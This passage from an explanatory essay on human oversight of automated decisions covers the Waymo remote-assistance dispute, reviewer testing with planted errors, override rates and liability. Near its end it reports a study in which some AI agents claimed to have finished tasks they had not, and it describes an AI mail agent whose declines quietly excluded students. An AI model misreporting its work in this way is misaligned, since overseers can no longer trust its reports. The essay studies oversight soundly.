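Being honest about AI use can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for a task were trusted less than people who did not. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more.

This gives an organisation a reason to hide how its system works and risk getting caught. Suppose that admitting how the system works lowers trust in the organisation by 10 points, and getting caught hiding it lowers trust by 20. Hiding it then loses less trust on average if the chance of getting caught is below a half. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that forces disclosure, or makes exposure more likely, could do more than an appeal to honesty.

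Schilke and Reimann studied people who admitted using AI, so their results apply most directly to cases where automation is presented as human work. Waymo had the opposite problem, and nobody knows whether a company loses as much trust by admitting that people help its machines.

The mental-health service Koko offers a rough real-world comparison. In 2022, it let volunteers send about 4,000 people support messages drafted by GPT-3, an early language model. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones written by people alone, but that the messages stopped working once recipients learned a machine had helped. He published no figures for the drop.

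### Did the anger last?

Surveys after the Cruise scandal do not show a lasting loss of trust in driverless cars. In early 2023, AAA, an American motoring association, found that 68% of Americans were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure was 66% in early 2024, three months after Cruise lost its permits, and 61% a year later. In San Francisco, support for driverless cars rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to polls by the advocacy group GrowSF.

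Waymo kept growing after Cruise's scandal, even though people in experiments by Longoni, Cian and Kyung expected one algorithm's failure to recur in others. By 2025, many people in San Francisco had ridden in a Waymo car or saw one every day, and that experience may have mattered more to them than another company's scandal. The polls cannot show how much faster support would have grown without the scandal.

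There is less evidence about the Waymo dispute. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May, starting about two weeks after the hearing. Few respondents rated either driverless cars (9%) or Uber and Lyft (12%) safe from accidents, and the difference could be due to chance. The survey included no question about remote assistants and has no figure from before the hearing for comparison.

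There is also no clear sign that passengers left. Waymo reported on 17 February that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, but a single figure cannot show a trend. Only 5% of the people in the Los Angeles survey had used a driverless taxi in the past year, so most of those who were angry were not riders who could stop using the service.

### From anger to new laws

Politicians acted after the hearing, though often for other reasons as well. Markey asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate remote assistance and promised a bill. In May 2026, a House transport bill included a rule requiring all remote assistants for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

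California passed a law in September. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reports that it takes effect in July 2028 and requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States. An April version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have covered both. If Waymo's description of its assistants is right, the company may be able to keep them in the Philippines. The distinction between drivers and assistants, which much of the public missed in February, could decide whether the rule affects Waymo.

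State Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the law, gave mostly other reasons for it. His office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes a power cut in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars in San Francisco, with emergency workers waiting up to 53 minutes to reach a company. It does not mention the hearing in Washington.

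Elsewhere, jobs became a large part of the argument. Minneapolis considered requiring a paid safety monitor in every driverless car, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). These monitors would do the job Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe and face the same difficulties of watching a machine that rarely fails. In Massachusetts, the governor dropped a plan to legalise driverless taxis after a union of ride-hailing drivers opposed it, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). Drivers worried about their jobs have a lasting reason to oppose robotaxis, however honestly a company describes its remote assistants.

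California's law will make companies report crashes, blocked roads and how quickly their staff respond. CalMatters' summary mentions no duty to report how often a car signals for human help.

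## What would make a human check strong enough to carry responsibility?

A reviewer can fairly share responsibility for a wrong output only if she had a realistic chance of catching it. Counting how often people help a machine does not show whether they could have stopped it from doing harm.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she can influence what happens, knows enough about the system and the situation, has control of herself, and wants to do the job properly. An employer can do little about a reviewer with bad intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more people will want to do the job well if it is satisfying.

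In the benefits office, these conditions come down to five things that the employer controls and an outsider could test:

| The clerk needs | What that means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | She can open the payment records, not just the software's summary | Plant files whose summary is wrong and whose records are right, and count how many she catches |
| Power | She can turn a refusal into an approval | Follow a sample of her changes through to the letters that go out |
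| Time | She can finish a careful check | Compare the logged time per file with the time a careful check takes |
| Competence | She can assess a claim herself | Give her some files without the software's recommendation |
| Freedom from penalty | Disagreeing does not harm her career | Compare the appraisals of equally accurate clerks who disagree often and rarely |

A person who has power can still fail if the other conditions are missing. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The alarm system sent the monitoring office a message without the fire's exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day and working alone, sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The fire brigade did not get a call until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

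People may also use their power in only some cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, looked at more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, and most of them thought their managers were making the decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. But in a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager reads the applications that the software marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as fully automated. An employer should measure the manager's reading time for rejections separately, because an average over all candidates would hide the problem.

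### Planting errors and reading the logs

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training. Airports already use a similar method. Software inserts images of prohibited items into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a small test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, someone who reviewed 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, would catch about nine errors and object to 98 correct outputs. A test of human checking therefore has to count false alarms as well as errors caught.

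Measuring a clerk's catch rate also requires many planted errors. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 80%. If she catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The office would have to collect results for months before judging one clerk, though it could judge the whole team sooner. It would also have to make sure no planted refusal reached a real claimant.

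Time logs take less work. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the cases get harder. A log can prove that a reviewer had too little time, as the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna did, but not that she read the file, because she may have left it open while doing something else.

Override rates, meaning how often reviewers reject the machine's output, are most informative when the office assigns files at random. Suppose one clerk rejects 1% of the recommendations and her colleague rejects 6%. If each clerk gets enough randomly assigned files, the difference must come from the clerks, so at least one of them is often wrong. To find out which, a third person has to check a sample of both clerks' files from scratch.

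Whether reviewers can disagree without penalty is harder to test, since few managers will admit to punishing disagreement. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the regulator said in 2019 that reviewers must feel confident they will not suffer for overriding the system. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. A reviewer who gives way may lack confidence in her own judgment, like the doctors in the heart-sound trial who abandoned correct diagnoses.

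Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge two objections to this measurement. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to rank staff. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. For example, a clerk who has to override 2% of recommendations can pick them at random. The office could reduce both problems by reporting results by team and using them to set workloads, but then it would not learn which clerks need help.

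### A veto, a choice or a conversation

The route planner that Chiodo and colleagues describe illustrates a more abstract test, which asks what the person's answers can change. Applied to the clerk, it distinguishes three set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring.** She can only stop the process, as she can now.
- **Endpoint action.** She answers one question at the end, such as whether to refuse the claim, pay it or ask for more documents.
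- **Involved interaction.** She answers questions as the software works. It might ask her whether a payment is regular, recalculate the claimant's income, and then ask about the rent.

A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but cannot read the 1,048,576 options that would result if the machine combined them into a single choice. Mathematically the two are equivalent, so a fixed list of questions adds little to a single choice at the end, but Chiodo and colleagues recognise that the mathematics leaves out this important human limit.

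An organisation can also overstate the strength of its set-up. Chiodo and colleagues say that the bank in the SCHUFA case had reverted to trivial monitoring, although it could have made a real choice. A vendor could ask the clerk questions and ignore her answers. An auditor could check for this by rerunning old cases with different answers to see whether the results change.

One proposal is for regulators to encourage involved interaction between the person and the AI system, because it lets the person notice problems earlier and contribute what they know. But a long exchange can also tire them. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, testers refused a dangerous command less often after 50 requests than at the start. The number of requests matters less than whether the person knows something about each one that the system does not.

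### Does a better explanation make blame harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it. Each query the machine sends to the person reveals something about what it is doing, so a long exchange makes the system easier to explain. But each answer also changes the next query, which makes the human and machine contributions hard to separate. If the person makes only one decision, at the end, their contribution is clear but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

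It can be hard to establish whether a person's answer caused a system's failure. Suppose a clerk answers eight questions and the software then wrongly refuses a claim. If the office kept the right version of the software, investigators can rerun it with her third answer changed. But the software might then ask a question she never saw, and nobody can know how she would have answered it.

But the trade-off does not always hold. The mathematics defines the three set-ups, but the claim about responsibility rests on an informal argument that has counterexamples. Suppose the clerk has to answer the question "Is this payment monthly?" and wrongly answers "Yes". The record then shows both the reason for the refusal and her part in it. Without the question, investigators would know only that she pressed Approve.

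Another problem with the argument is that knowing who made the last decision does not settle who was responsible. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the human a scapegoat. A simple set-up makes it easy to find someone to blame, but not necessarily the right person.

### Two frameworks from 2026

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy. It breaks the reviewer's job into five questions: whether she has the right information, whether she can notice it, whether she can interpret it, whether she is able to act, and whether any action would help. The clerk might fail at the second question even if the office gave her the payment records, because the record that matters could be on the ninth page.

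They also distinguish three aims of oversight. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the machine fails. Catching the machine's errors is harder, and the hardest is for the person and machine together to do better than either alone. An office that promises to catch errors needs to test whether its clerks can do so, and showing that a clerk can take over in a power cut is not enough.

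Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave it to the other. This suggests the template helps organisations find gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduces harm.

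Baum and colleagues note that a person who must approve every step an AI agent takes loses the benefit of having an agent. They propose that the person in charge write an "agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh, and when it must stop and ask. The person then inspects the results and revises the agenda.

Inspecting decisions together can reveal harm that no single decision shows. In one example, an agent that answers mail for the head of a research group also declines some meetings each day, always for a sensible reason. Over a week, most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students who wanted supervision. Similarly, a benefits manager could tell the software never to refuse a claim because of a payment that appears only once, and then check each week for groups of claimants refused more often than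 expected.

The framework also covers who should answer when something goes wrong. If the manager wrote a careless agenda or skipped the inspections, she may deserve blame. If the agenda was sound but the software did not follow it, the vendor has to answer for that. If everyone did their job and harm happened anyway, the manager still owes an explanation.

An organisation could produce agendas and inspection records that change nothing. Baum and colleagues say their framework makes this illusion of control easier to spot, but they accept that it cannot prevent it. Agents can also mislead the inspector. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a manager would have to check the system's own records and not just the agent's summary. They conclude that organisations should wait before using a high-risk agent if the technology does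 not yet allow proper inspection of it.

### Remedies that do not rely on the reviewer

Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this, checklist audits and experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias, while an experiment can show whether staff catch errors. The heart-sound trial supports using experiments, since it exposed a weakness that no training record would have revealed.

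Vendors and deployers would pay for the experiments, and small firms would find them hardest to afford. The main objection is that a result may not apply to another workplace, or even to the same one after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the answers are unclear. That would save money, but a bad system with good paperwork could pass the checklist.

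**Companies could disclose how often people intervene.** The ICO already expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI, and why. Publishing the totals would cost little, though it could embarrass a company that has exaggerated its automation or its human review. Cruise's disclosure after its scandal shows that a company can produce such a figure, but it doesn't show that publishing it makes anyone safer.

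The main objection is that the override rate is ambiguous. Suppose a benefits office reports that clerks overturn 1% of the software's recommendations, and that all the overturned ones were wrong. The software might be wrong 1% of the time and the clerks catch every error, or it might be wrong 5% of the time and they catch a fifth. Outsiders could tell the difference if the office also published how often clerks catch errors planted to test them.

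Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable for overworking the people who oversee its AI system or failing to train them. They would extend a principle from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that asbestos can cause. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs could not prove which employer had made them ill, but the courts held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk.

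The deployer would pay, and might pass the cost on to customers or, in a benefits office, to taxpayers. The asbestos cases show that courts can divide responsibility this way, but they don't show that it would improve oversight. Critics say that the judges relied more on public policy than on legal principle, and a court may not want to extend to office work an exception made for a disease.

Testing clerks with planted errors might make the exception unnecessary. Suppose clerks catch 80% of the planted errors with ten minutes per file and 30% with three. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, 20 would get through at the slower pace and 70 at the faster one. The quota would then account for 50 of the 70, or 71%, so a claimant could argue that it probably caused her loss. A court might still hesitate to decide one person's case on an average, and an office that feared such claims might stop testing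 unless the law required it.

A human check is stronger when inquiries into failures look beyond the individual. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people who run a system acted in good faith on what they knew. They note that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, so an inquiry that looks only for a broken part or a careless person may find nothing useful. The public usually pays for the investigators, and the company pays for any changes. The Tempe crash investigation supports this approach, because it found problems with Uber's staffing and braking as well as the operator's phone use.

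One drawback of an inquiry is that it starts after someone has been hurt. The Tempe report also took 20 months, and no national agency will spend that long on one lost flat. A regulator could instead investigate a few hundred overturned refusals together, which might also reveal a fault that no single case would.

### Twenty seconds and twenty minutes

Suppose the benefits office gives one reviewer 20 seconds per case and another 20 minutes. A proper check still takes 10 minutes.

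| | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day | 1,350 | 22 |
| Staff cost per case, at £24 an hour | 13p | £8 |
| Independent information | She has no time to read the records | She can read them and phone an employer |
| Power | She can reject a recommendation but will rarely find a reason to | She can act on what she finds |
| Competence | She can hardly use it | It largely determines what she catches |
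| Freedom from penalty | One proper check uses up the time for 30 cases | She can check properly and still meet her target |

The first reviewer can fairly carry responsibility for an error that is obvious on the screen, such as a refusal addressed to the wrong person, but not for one that only the payment records would reveal. Twenty seconds may also be enough for a narrower job. If the software showed her one payment and she only had to check whether the payslip contained the word "arrears", she could do so reliably and would deserve some blame for a careless answer.

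The second reviewer has enough time, but that alone does not make her responsible. If her screen shows only "income above limit", she has nothing to check that reason against, even with 20 minutes. If her manager questions her every time she disagrees with the software, she may approve a refusal she thinks is wrong. Even with the records, the training and her manager's support, she will miss some errors that most careful people would miss. She can fairly be held responsible for how she did the check, but the vendor is still responsible for the fault in the software.

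The office would need 60 reviewers instead of one to give each case 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. If it can afford only one, she could spend her day on the 22 refusals that would do the most harm if wrong. The office should then state in the other 1,328 letters that nobody reviewed the claim, and explain how to ask for a person to review it.
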